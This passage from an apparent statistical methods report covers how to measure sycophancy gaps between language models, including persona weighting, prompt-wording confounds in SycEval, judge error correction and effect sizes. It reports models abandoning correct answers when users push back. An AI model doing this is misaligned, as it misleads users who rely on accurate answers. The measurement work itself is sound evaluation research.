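Results for every persona are most useful when there are few personas and each is a recognizable group. They are also necessary when the gap changes sign, since an average of 3 points is a poor summary of gaps that run from −6 to 13. But each persona's gap is much less certain than the average. In the fictional comparison, each gap has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so the lowest, −6, is only 1.9 standard errors from zero. We therefore can't name a persona for which A is clearly better, and singling out the most extreme of ten gaps requires a correction for multiple tests.

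The worst case matters when a small group could be seriously harmed and good treatment of everyone else wouldn't make up for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models wrongly agreed in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A developer worried about users with fixed false beliefs should look at the 34.2% figure rather than the average.

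The highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose a model's true rate is 24% for all ten personas and we estimate each rate from 300 independent replies. The highest of the ten estimates would then be nearly 4 points too high on average. With 50 personas it would be 5.5 points too high, so we can't compare worst cases from studies with different numbers of personas. We can avoid this bias by using half the items to find the worst persona and the other half to measure its rate.

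The best basis for choosing a model for a known product is an average weighted by how common each persona is among its real users. These weights can decide which model looks less sycophantic. In the fictional comparison, if the three personas with negative gaps made up 60% of users and the other seven made up 40%, with users split equally within each group, the weighted gap would be exactly zero. If those three personas were any more common, A would be the less sycophantic model for that product.

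Unequal weights also make the average less precise. With these weights, the standard error for the ten fixed personas rises from 1.27 to 1.42 points, because the result depends heavily on three of them. The weights may be wrong too, especially if a company takes them from a survey or last year's customers.

The personalisation studies don't provide such weights. Jain and colleagues studied real people, but all were students, and the researchers chose whom to invite partly to balance gender and politics. The other studies used invented users. The usual unweighted average counts every persona equally, as if all were equally common. When nobody knows the real shares, publishing the gap for each persona lets readers apply their own weights.

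## Can prompt wording reverse a comparison?

The wording of a prompt, like the user persona, can change while the item stays the same. Model A might cave in more than model B to one phrasing of an objection but less to another. How we can handle this depends on whether the wording varies at random or together with something the benchmark is meant to measure.

Suppose the gap between A and B has a standard deviation of 4 points across all reasonable phrasings of the user's objection. The standard error of 1.27 points applies only to the one phrasing tested. For a claim about objections in general, it rises to √(1.27² + 4²), or 4.2 points. Spreading the same 3,000 replies per model over 4 phrasings would reduce it to about 2.4 points, and 16 phrasings would reduce it to 1.6. Averaging over phrasings works in the same way as averaging over personas. We would need more than one phrasing to estimate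 the 4-point standard deviation.

Suppose we want to know whether the models defer more to experts. In our prompts, the doctor says "the answer is X", while the student only asks "are you sure?". Any difference in caving could come from the user's expertise or from the named answer. Testing 30,000 items instead of 300 would only give a more precise estimate of the two effects combined. This extra difference between the prompts is a confound, and we can remove it only by writing a new prompt, such as one where the student also says "the answer is X".

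If each developer tests its own model with its own prompt, the gap between the models' scores includes the effect of the prompts. Giving both models the same prompts makes the gap accurate for those prompts, but we may still misidentify its cause. For example, we might conclude that one model resists experts better when it only resists named answers better.

### A benchmark that changed two things at once

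The audit *Are You Sure You're Sure?* reports that SycEval contains a confound of this kind. In SycEval, the user objects either before or after the model answers. On a set of mathematics questions, SycEval reported sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the objection came before the answer and 56.52% when it came after. It attributed the 5.23-point difference to timing. It found no significant difference on medical questions.

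SycEval uses four strengths of objection, from weakest to strongest: a bare objection, one with a claim of expertise, one with an invented justification, and one with a fake citation. Objections made before the model answers name an answer at every strength, because the model hasn't yet given one to dispute. Objections made after the model answers name one only at the two stronger strengths. At the two weaker ones, the user can say "I think you are wrong" without proposing an alternative.

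The audit added the missing condition, a late objection that names an answer. Comparing it with SycEval's late objection shows the effect of naming an answer, and comparing it with the early objection shows the effect of timing. The researchers sampled 20 replies per item in each condition at a temperature of 0.7, because greedy decoding (temperature zero) can hide caving that occurs in only a minority of replies. They calculated the follow rate, the share of replies that give the answer the user pushes. The user pushes the correct answer when the model's first answer was wrong, and a wrong answer otherwise.

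For each item, they subtracted the follow rate in one condition from the rate in the other, then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the differences. This test ranks the differences by size, ignoring sign, and checks whether the positive or the negative ones rank higher overall. It keeps the comparison paired and doesn't assume that the differences follow a bell curve.

The table shows the effects on the follow rate in percentage points. The last column gives the sum of the two effects, which SycEval's original design would measure.

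| Model and task | Naming an answer | Objecting first | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 | +31.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 | +15.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 | +34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, free-form | +26.8 | −14.4 | +12.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B, free-form | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) | +20.8 |

In all five cases, the original design would suggest that models follow the user more when the objection comes first. When naming is held constant, the effect of timing reverses in three of the five.

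In Llama's free-form results, naming an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two weaker objection strengths, where SycEval's late objection names none. At the two stronger strengths, where the late objection already names an answer, the differences were 5.9 and 4.3 points and not significant. Naming also confounds SycEval's comparison of strengths, because the objection first names an answer at the same step where it first gives a justification. Llama's follow rate rose most at that step, by 16.8 points.

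The audit's corrected comparison still changes more than timing. In the multiple-choice test, the user tells the model it is wrong in the late version but asks why X is the answer in the early version. In the free-form test, the user claims the answer in the late version but only reports having seen the claim in the early version. Models might give less weight to a claim that the user doesn't make themselves. The naming effect is better supported, because its two prompts differ only in the added sentence.

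We also can't say how much of SycEval's 5.23 points comes from naming, because SycEval tested commercial models and averaged over all four strengths, while the audit tested three small open models.

### Following the user is not always caving

Like a flip rate, the follow rate combines giving up right answers with correcting wrong ones. It also has a built-in difference between the conditions, because when the user names no answer, a model that backs down can choose the user's preferred answer only by luck. The share of right answers given up is a closer measure of sycophancy, and the audit reports it for the multiple-choice tests.

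| Model | Late objection, no answer named | Late objection, answer named | Early objection, answer named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18.5% | 43.5% | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6.9% |

For Llama, naming an answer raises this share by about 30 points and the follow rate by 48.9 points. For Qwen 3 4B, naming an answer doesn't raise this share at all. Its follow rate rises by 14.1 points because the model accepts more corrections, fixing 42.4% of its wrong answers instead of 13.8%. It would be a mistake to call that more sycophancy, so the audit recommends reporting the two directions separately.

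The order of Llama and Qwen 2.5 also changes with the template. Llama gives up right answers 10.8 points more often than Qwen under SycEval's late objection, but 1.9 points less often under its early one. The 10.8-point gap did disappear, but the evidence of a reversal is weak because the models answered different sets of items (60 for Llama and 42 for Qwen) and 1.9 points could easily be noise.

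### Moving one instruction

Benchmark prompts often include an instruction to reply in a fixed format so that a program can score the answer. SycEval puts this instruction in the user's objection, but it could also go in the original question. The audit tested both placements on multiple-choice items, with the user arguing for a wrong answer each time.

Moving the instruction from the objection to the question increased caving by 19.0 points in Qwen 2.5 3B and reduced it by 7.8 points in Qwen 3 4B. Both figures come from the same 36 items, which both models had first answered correctly.

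To find out whether the models respond differently, we have to test the difference between their two shifts. Checking each shift's significance separately isn't enough, because a significant effect and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. The audit subtracted one model's shift from the other's on each item and found a difference of 26.8 points (p = 0.0059). The results for each model alone are less stable. Qwen 2.5's shift has a p-value of 0.046 on the 36 shared items, but it falls to 14.3 points (p = 0.085) on all 42 items the model answered correctly. For Qwen 3's shift, the audit gives p = 0.017 in one table and p = 0.10 in another.

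The effect of the instruction changes direction, but Qwen 3 caves less often than Qwen 2.5 in both placements. With the instruction in the objection, Qwen 2.5 caves in 33.2% of replies and Qwen 3 in 7.8%. With it in the question, the rates are 47.5% and 0%. Qwen 3's lead nearly doubles, from 25.4 to 47.5 percentage points, and a change of that size could easily reverse a gap of a few points.

The wording of the two instructions also differed slightly. The free-form test avoided this by moving SycEval's own instruction unchanged. That lowered Llama's follow rate by 5.1 points (p = 0.0025) and raised Qwen 3's by 0.7. On the 188 questions the models shared, their shifts differed by 6.1 points (p = 0.0475).

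We can use the audit's free-form follow rates to see how the gap between these two models depends on the template.

| Template | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 4B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer named, instruction in the objection | 32.3% | 25.5% | 6.8 |
| No answer named, instruction in the question | 27.2% | 26.2% | 1.0 |
| Answer named, instruction in the objection | 78.1% | 57.8% | 20.3 |
| Answer named, instruction in the question | 73.5% | 53.1% | 20.4 |

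Llama looks about as sycophantic as Qwen or far more so, depending on the template. The last two rows are less closely matched, because the program that writes the objections reads each model's first answer and may therefore argue for different answers with the two models. In those rows, moving the instruction lowers both rates by nearly the same amount, which makes the 6.1-point difference in the unnamed condition seem less reliable.

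Qwen 3's shift of 0.7 points isn't significant, but that alone doesn't show it is negligible. The audit therefore applied an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter, with a preset margin of 4.5 points either way. The shift passed only narrowly (p = 0.0415), and the result doesn't rule out a shift of 3 or 4 points. That would be small next to the naming results but as large as the gap between A and B.

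Reply length may explain some of Llama's behavior. In the multiple-choice test, when the instruction was in the objection, Llama's median reply to the objection was one character long, and it caved in 80.1% of replies. When the instruction was in the question, the median reply was 284 characters long, and it caved in 73.2%. With no instruction, it caved in 59.5%. The 7-point difference between the two instruction positions isn't significant on 38 items, and the audit doesn't establish the mechanism.

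The audit tested models from two families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the researchers couldn't afford to test frontier models. Thirty-six items are enough to make effects of 45 points convincing, but they are few for judging how one model's shift differs from another's. The researchers repeated one naming experiment with new replies to the same 82 items and got the same effects to within a point. Twenty replies per item had evidently removed most of the prediction noise, but the researchers didn't test whether the effects would be the same with other items.

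### How much variance comes from wording?

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary variation in prompts affects scores, whereas the audit looked for particular confounds. They altered prompts from existing benchmarks, without changing the correct answers, by adding typos, splitting words, padding with spaces or quotation marks, inserting extra context, and paraphrasing questions. They tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models.

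They split the variance of a model's scores the way data noise is separated from prediction noise, but used different versions of the prompt instead of repeated replies. Variance between versions of the same item made up about half of the total variance for most of the open models and more than 25% for the two commercial ones.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, so a single score has a variance of 0.21. If half of that variance is within items, two randomly chosen versions of the same question will give different results 21% of the time. Romanou and colleagues drew only one reply for each version, so this figure also includes any changes that would have happened with an identical prompt. It is therefore an upper limit on how often the change in wording itself alters the result.

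Some of the changes were also severe. The default typo setting has a 50% chance of altering each word. Paraphrases lowered scores much less. Even the worst of three kinds of paraphrase lowered the average score across six multiple-choice benchmarks by about a point or less for seven of the eight models. It lowered GPT-5's average by 5.7 points, compared with 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.5, so mild rewording could still change the gap between those two models by several points.

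At first sight, Messing found something very different. On the MMLU knowledge test, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompt wordings, and all the terms involving wording together produced 2.7% of the variance. This figure describes the variance of the average score, while Brittlebench's describes the variance of a single answer. In a simplified version of Messing's formula, for N items, V wordings and R repeated replies, the variance of the average is

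σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(item × wording)/(NV) + σ²(repeat)/(NVR)

If each wording causes errors on different items, the third variance is large. That variance makes single answers unpredictable but hardly affects an average over hundreds of items. If one wording lowers the score on every item, the second variance is large, and adding items doesn't reduce it. Brittlebench's prompt share combines the last three variances before averaging over items.

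The 2.7% is also specific to a design with 200 questions, four wordings, three models, three temperatures and eight repetitions. With many more questions, the item term would shrink and wording would account for a larger share of what remained.

As with personas, a wording changes the gap between two models only if it affects them unequally. Wording can also affect judges unequally. On Messing's safety items, these differences between judges in how wording affected them produced 12.4% of the variance in the average, while wording alone produced almost none.

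### Generalizability theory

These calculations come from generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurement. Analysts using it must decide what they are ranking and which conditions the ranking should generalize over. Depending on these choices, the same variation can count as a real difference or as error.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied it to leaderboards for AI agents, which are models that use software tools for multi-step tasks. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. The main dataset had 29,923 task attempts by 54 models with 13 scaffolds on nine benchmarks.

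For a ranking of models on one benchmark, with t tasks and s scaffolds, reliability is

R = σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × task)/t + σ²(model × scaffold)/s + σ²(residual)/(ts))

R can be read as the squared correlation between the models' measured scores and the scores they would get averaged over every task and scaffold of the kind tested. Scaffolds that help all models equally don't appear in the formula because they don't change the ranking.

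Hardy and colleagues found reliabilities from 0.935 to 0.994 when they ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold. When they ranked the models themselves, so that an advantage tied to one scaffold counted as error, reliability fell to between 0.148 and 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by less than 0.10, because more tasks don't reduce the error from scaffolds.

Online-Mind2Web tests web browsing with 300 tasks. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise its reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. If the 0.153 limit is based on the two scaffolds in the data, the model-by-scaffold variance is about 11 times the variance between models, and reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take more than 30 scaffolds. But two scaffolds are far too few to estimate this variance well. A related measure of how much two scaffolds agree on the ranking was 0.151, with a 95% interval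 from 0.004 to 0.577.

In a sycophancy benchmark, the wording of the objection can play the same role as the scaffold. Evidence that A gives in more than B under one fixed wording may be very reliable, as the rankings of fixed combinations were. Showing that A is more sycophantic in general requires testing several wordings, and adding 3,000 items with the same wording is no substitute.

For a single pair of models, the standard error of the gap is easier to interpret than the reliability coefficient R, which depends on which models are included. If we remove the best and worst ones, σ²(model) falls and so does R, even though we measure the remaining models just as precisely. A reliability of 0.8 also doesn't mean that each pair has an 80% probability of being in the right order.

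In Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the effect of a scaffold on a particular model had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, after allowing for effects shared by all the models. This variation alone would therefore give the gap between two models tested under one scaffold a standard deviation of √2 × 3.5, or about 4.9 points. The leaderboard's own intervals, which cover only repeated runs of the same tasks, separated 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs, but intervals that also allowed for new tasks and scaffolds separated none.

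### Is the model sensitive, or the scorer?

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the way programs score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. For multiple-choice questions, they compared a judge that reads the model's written answer with a common automatic method that checks the probability the model assigns to each option.

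On ARC-Challenge, a science test, Gemma 2's accuracy under the automatic method ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points. The model mostly kept giving the same answers, but the automatic method failed to recognize them.

The rankings became more stable too. For the four open models tested with both methods, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge and from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test. On GPQA-Diamond, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for GPQA, but this includes three commercial models, which the automatic method couldn't score. Adding models of very different ability makes a ranking look more stable, so 0.50 is the fairer figure to compare with 0.15.

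A good automatic scorer can do as well as a judge. The scorer for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, recognized different ways of writing the same expression and had a rank correlation of 0.96, the same as the judge's.

In Messing's MMLU test, a fifth wording omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, and the program cut off many of the replies before they reached an answer. Messing excluded that wording. Including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. Some of the large drops in Brittlebench may have a similar cause, since its multiple-choice tests also ask for an answer letter.

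Scoring doesn't explain everything, however. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On GPQA-Diamond, Gemma 2 was consistently right or consistently wrong on only 52% of the questions. The researchers used greedy decoding, so random sampling is unlikely to be the reason. Wording seems to have changed whether many individual answers were correct while leaving the average almost the same, as we would expect if the item-by-wording variance is large and the variance from wording alone is small.

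This evidence comes from questions with answer keys. In the SycEval audit, a program scored multiple-choice answers by exact match, and adding a sentence that named an answer still had effects of up to 48.9 points. A better scorer wouldn't remove these effects, because the added sentence changes what the user tells the model.

### Small shifts and large changes in rank

Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested how prompts that aren't meant to mislead the model affect rankings in *MÖVE*, a benchmark for the German public sector. They had 15 models summarize 850 European Union legal documents under three prompts: a generic one, the benchmark's usual one, and one that asked for four specific sections. They scored the summaries on three measures and averaged the scores.

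A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the three prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet some models moved by up to 7 places in the ranking by overall score, and by up to 10 in the ranking by BERTScore, which measures how closely a summary matches a reference text in meaning.

Both results are possible because the models are close together. Fifteen models spread over 0.242 are on average 0.017 apart, so the typical prompt effect of 0.034 is about twice the distance between neighbours. Models in the middle of the table are closer still, so a change of 0.01 or 0.02 can move one several places. Some of the movement may be noise that would appear with an unchanged prompt. However, part of the 0.034 is a general rise in scores under the more specific prompts, which doesn't affect the order.

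Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The average for the overall score was 0.683, so changing the prompt reversed about 16% of pairs, or 17 of the 105. On BERTScore alone, τ was 0.505, and about a quarter of the pairs reversed. The strongest and weakest groups of models stayed separate under all three prompts, and most of the large changes in rank were among models in the middle.

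## Can the scorer create or hide a small gap?

In the fictional comparison, a judge marked every reply as caving in or holding firm, and the standard errors so far don't account for mistakes in those marks. Two numbers describe how often a judge is right. Sensitivity is the share of sycophantic replies that it marks as caving in. Specificity is the share of the other replies that it marks as holding firm, and one minus specificity is the false-positive rate.

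If a model's true rate of caving is θ, the rate the judge reports is on average

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the caves that the judge catches, and the second counts the firm replies that it marks as caves by mistake.

### Equal errors shrink a gap

Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models. When we subtract one observed rate from the other, the part that doesn't depend on θ cancels:

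observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The factor in brackets is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose marks are unrelated to the truth. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, J is 0.85. True rates of 24% and 21% then appear as 25.4% and 22.85%, so the 3-point gap shrinks to 2.55 points. The noise in the scores stays about the same, so detecting the gap takes about 1.4 times as many items (1/0.85²).

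Real judges can be much worse. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark about chatbots' long-term memories, compared its sycophancy judge with human labels on 50 replies. The published figures imply that the judge flagged 25 of 31 sycophantic replies and passed 14 of 19 acceptable ones. J is then 0.54, and a true 3-point gap would be measured as 1.6 points. But with only 19 acceptable replies, the 95% interval for specificity runs from about 51% to 88%.

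### Unequal errors create one

Now suppose two models both cave in 20% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the caves of each. Its false-positive rate is 5% on the first model and 8% on the second, perhaps because the second model likes to say "that's a fair point" before repeating the right answer. The observed rates are

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22.0%

0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.08 = 24.4%

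The 2.4-point gap comes entirely from the judge. More items would only make it more significant.

False positives matter more than missed caves here because most replies hold firm. If the false-positive rates were equal and the sensitivities differed by 3 points, the false gap would be only 0.6 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested how large such errors get when the truth is known. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered MMLU-Pro questions. Two judges read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

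| Subject | True gap | Judged by Mistral Large | Judged by Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | −4.0 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +1.2 |

In mathematics and biology, all four 95% intervals lie entirely on the wrong side of zero. In biology, Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. In law, it got the gap right only by luck, because it overestimated both models' accuracy by the same amount, at 72% and 70% when the true figures were 33% and 31%.

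These judges graded correctness rather than sycophancy, and their job was harder than most because they couldn't see the final answer. The effsizes may therefore differ for sycophancy judges, but a judge of tone has at least as much opportunity to react to a model's style.

### Correcting the rates with human labels

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the first equation for the true rate:

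θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as judges. People label a sample of replies that the judge has also marked, and comparing the labels with the marks gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In simulations with 200 human labels, the corrected 95% intervals covered the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw marks almost never covered it, except for a few values of the true rate.

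The correction adds uncertainty because the error rates are themselves estimates. If m₁ of the labelled replies are sycophantic and m₀ are not, the squared standard error for one model's rate is approximately

SE² = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of replies the judge marked, q₀ is specificity and q₁ is sensitivity.

When correcting the gap, it matters a great deal whether we assume that the judge's error rates are the same for both models. If they are, the corrected gap is the observed gap divided by J. The table shows the correction for models A and B with and without this assumption. It assumes that the labels give a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 each time, and that half of the labelled replies are sycophantic.

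| Analysis | Human labels | Gap | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | 0 | 3.0 | 1.27 | 2.36 |
| One pair of error rates for both models | 200 | 3.5 | 1.50 | 2.35 |
| Separate error rates for each model | 400 | 3.5 | 3.40 | 1.04 |

The shared correction enlarges the gap and its standard error by nearly the same factor, so the evidence for a difference hardly changes. Estimating the scorer's error rates separately for each model makes the result inconclusive, because the labels alone contribute about 3.1 points of standard error. Reducing that contribution to 1.5 points would take roughly 830 labels per model.

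The shared version assumes that the scorer's errors are equal for both models, so it can't correct for unequal errors. In Fiedler's data it made the estimates worse, moving Mistral Large's from −4.6 to −8.9 points in mathematics and from −12.7 to −33.0 in biology. Dividing by a small J also magnifies any difference between the models' error rates. A non-significant difference in J is not enough to justify using the shared version, because the measured difference in mathematics wasn't statistically significant and the estimate still got worse.

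Fiedler found that a form of prediction-powered inference worked better. This method starts from the average human label for each model and adjusts it:

estimate = human average on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's average on all replies − judge's average on the labelled sample)

The weight λ falls towards zero when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In mathematics, the estimates were −0.9 and −0.8 points, with intervals that included the true gap. In biology, they had the right sign but were about three times too large.

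Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen formula because, unlike prediction-powered inference, it remains unbiased when sycophantic replies are more common in the labelled sample than in the benchmark. But their result assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same, and these may differ between two models. For a small gap, it is safer to label a random sample of each model's replies to the same items.

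Lee and colleagues show that correcting a judge's scores with human labels is sometimes no more precise than using the same labels for a plain human evaluation. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the Rogan-Gladen correction gives a more precise estimate at any true rate. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data met this condition, although one did on an easier benchmark.

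### Testing against a threshold

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the same error rates to test whether a model's failure rate is below a limit α. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at or above the limit, so a false positive means certifying an unsafe model. The test first converts the limit to the rate the judge would report for a model exactly on it:

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

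TPR is the judge's sensitivity and FPR its false-positive rate. The test then lowers α′ by a margin that covers the noise in the judge's marks and in both estimated error rates. At the 5% level, with n marks from the judge, the model passes if its observed rate is below

α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′)/n + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀)

Suppose the limit is 25% and the judge has our usual error rates. The judge has marked 10,000 replies, and people have labelled 100, of which 25 are sycophantic. Then α′ is 26.25%, and the model passes if the judge marks fewer than 22.2% of its replies as sycophantic, which corresponds to a corrected rate of about 20%. If the error rates were known exactly, a corrected rate of about 24% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "Oracle Gap". A test using only the 100 human labels would require a rate below 18%.

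The paper's theorem is weaker than its abstract, which says the method guarantees control of false positives in finite samples. The theorem bounds the false-positive rate by 5% plus an error term of unstated size that shrinks with the square roots of the sample sizes. With 25 sycophantic labels, that term might not be negligible. The paper acknowledges that its normal approximations may fail for very small labelled samples or rare failures.

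Feng and colleagues ran the test on simulated data, on two sets of offensive comments and on SafeRLHF, a set of human preference data for making models safer. The rate of false certifications stayed near the intended 5%. The test detected safe models more often than a test using only human labels when the judge was good, and less often when the judge was poor. Prediction-powered inference usually had more power than Feng and colleagues' test, but their test shows which kind of judge error is responsible for a result.

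The test compares one model with one limit, so if B passes at 25% and A doesn't, that is not evidence of a gap between them, just as a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

### What does a good kappa establish?

Few sycophancy studies correct their scores. Most instead report how well the judge agrees with people, often as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

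Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if they assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they do now. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

A judge with a high kappa broadly applies the same definition as the human raters, but its mistakes can still fall unequally on the two models. In the example with false-positive rates of 5% and 8%, kappa is 0.82 for the first model, 0.76 for the second and 0.79 overall, yet the judge creates a gap of 2.4 points. Published kappas for sycophancy judges are often lower. PersistBench reports 0.54, Jain and colleagues report 0.63 on 300 replies, and the SycEval audit found 0.70 on 35.

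Reliably detecting the difference between those two false-positive rates would take about 1,050 human-labeled firm replies per model. Validation samples are much smaller. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), for example, used 70 pairs of posts and replies per dataset.

Kappa also depends on how common sycophancy is in the sample. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a kappa of 0.85 when half of the replies are sycophantic and 0.40 when 2% are.

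The way researchers choose replies for checking causes a related problem. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how prompts affect sycophancy, checked 500 replies, split evenly where possible between those the judge had marked sycophantic and those it had not. If people confirmed 90% of the judge's decisions in each half, the judge would appear to catch 90% of sycophantic replies. But if the judge marks only 20% of all replies as sycophantic, then 26% actually are, and the judge catches only 69% of them. Weighting each half by its share of all replies fixes this. *SyPS* also excluded replies that people found unclear, which may be the ones a judge is most likely to get wrong.

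### The human labels are uncertain too

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but annotators don't always agree. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators sorted 48 conversations into sycophantic, not sycophantic and indeterminate. Pairs of annotators agreed 86.1% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, was 0.67. Jain and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other 75.2% of the time, while the judge agreed with their majority 81.5% of the time. This doesn't show that the judge is better than a person, because the majority label of three annotators is less variable than one annotator's label.

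*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy, from persona prompts to language model judges. None of the studies it reviewed measured whether people perceive the replies as sycophantic. One study used crowdworkers, but they rated the model's overall performance. The paper recommends that researchers who haven't measured human perception use terms such as "agreeableness bias" instead of "sycophancy".

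This objection seems strong for flattery and softened criticism, which are sycophantic in large part because of their effect on the reader. It is weaker when a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, because that leaves the user worse off whether or not they notice.

More recent studies do compare judges with human labels, but the researchers often provide those labels themselves. Jain and all four coauthors, for example, helped annotate the replies. Such checks show that the judge follows the researchers' definition, but not whether users would call the same replies sycophantic.

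### Would another judge give the same gap?

Researchers sometimes use several judges and accept a label when the judges agree. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of models that process images, a third judge decided the cases where the first two disagreed (between 2.3% and 8.0% of labels). This method can't correct mistakes that the first two judges share.

*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, shows how often two judges can make the same mistake. The researchers reviewed all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. They also checked 100 replies on which the judges agreed and found 10 that both had wrongly passed. The judges' errors were therefore mostly failures to catch sycophancy, and these would have helped a tutor more if its sycophancy was subtler.

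The most detailed recent evidence on disagreement between judge models comes from finance, not sycophancy tests. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from different companies score 1,946 earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and political risk, with identical instructions. The average rank correlation between two models' scores was 0.52. It was 0.85 for sentiment but 0.23 for a measure that required the models to count specific words and divide by the length of the text. The correlation was low partly because the models estimated the length badly, and it rose to 0.47 when the texts' actual lengths were used.

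On average, differences that all models recognized between the calls made up 34% of the variance in scores. Another 33% came from some models consistently giving higher scores than others, and 32% from models reacting differently to particular calls. The models' stated confidence did not help identify the reliable scores.

If the same judge scores both models, its tendency to score everything high cancels out of the gap, as it does with personas. Its reactions to particular texts average out over many items unless they are tied to the style of one of the models. The finance study does not have two models to compare.

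Averaging the seven models' scores made rankings of the calls fairly reliable, with reliability reaching 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 10 of the 13 measures. The score values themselves reached 0.80 for only five measures. If sycophancy judges behave similarly, a panel of them would be more reliable for ranking models than for estimating that a model caves 21% of the time. Even for a ranking, the analyst should report the gap under each judge, because gaps of +6 and 0 points from two judges have the same average as gaps of +3 and +3.

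## How large must a difference be to matter?

Even if the judge made no mistakes and we had tested enough items and personas to be sure that A's rate of caving in is 3 points higher than B's, we would still have to decide whether 3 points matters. We couldn't settle that by collecting more data.

### Six measures of one gap

Statisticians call a measure of how large a difference is an effect size. Here are six for the fictional comparison.

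| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gap | 24% − 21% | 3 points |
| Risk ratio | 0.24 / 0.21 | 1.14 |
| Odds ratio | (0.24 / 0.76) / (0.21 / 0.79) | 1.19 |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin √0.24 − 2 arcsin √0.21 | 0.07 |
| Cohen's d | gap / standard deviation of single scores = 0.03 / 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Cohen's d_z, over items | mean difference / standard deviation of the differences = 3 / 22 | 0.14 |

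The raw gap is the easiest measure to connect to consequences. If we use A instead of B, we get one extra sycophantic reply for about every 33 times a user insists on a mistake (1/0.03).

The risk ratio is more informative when rates are low. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% is only 0.3 percentage points, but it means four times as many sycophantic replies. However, the ratio depends on which outcome we count. A gives sycophantic replies 1.14 times as often as B, while B gives non-sycophantic replies only 1.04 times as often as A.

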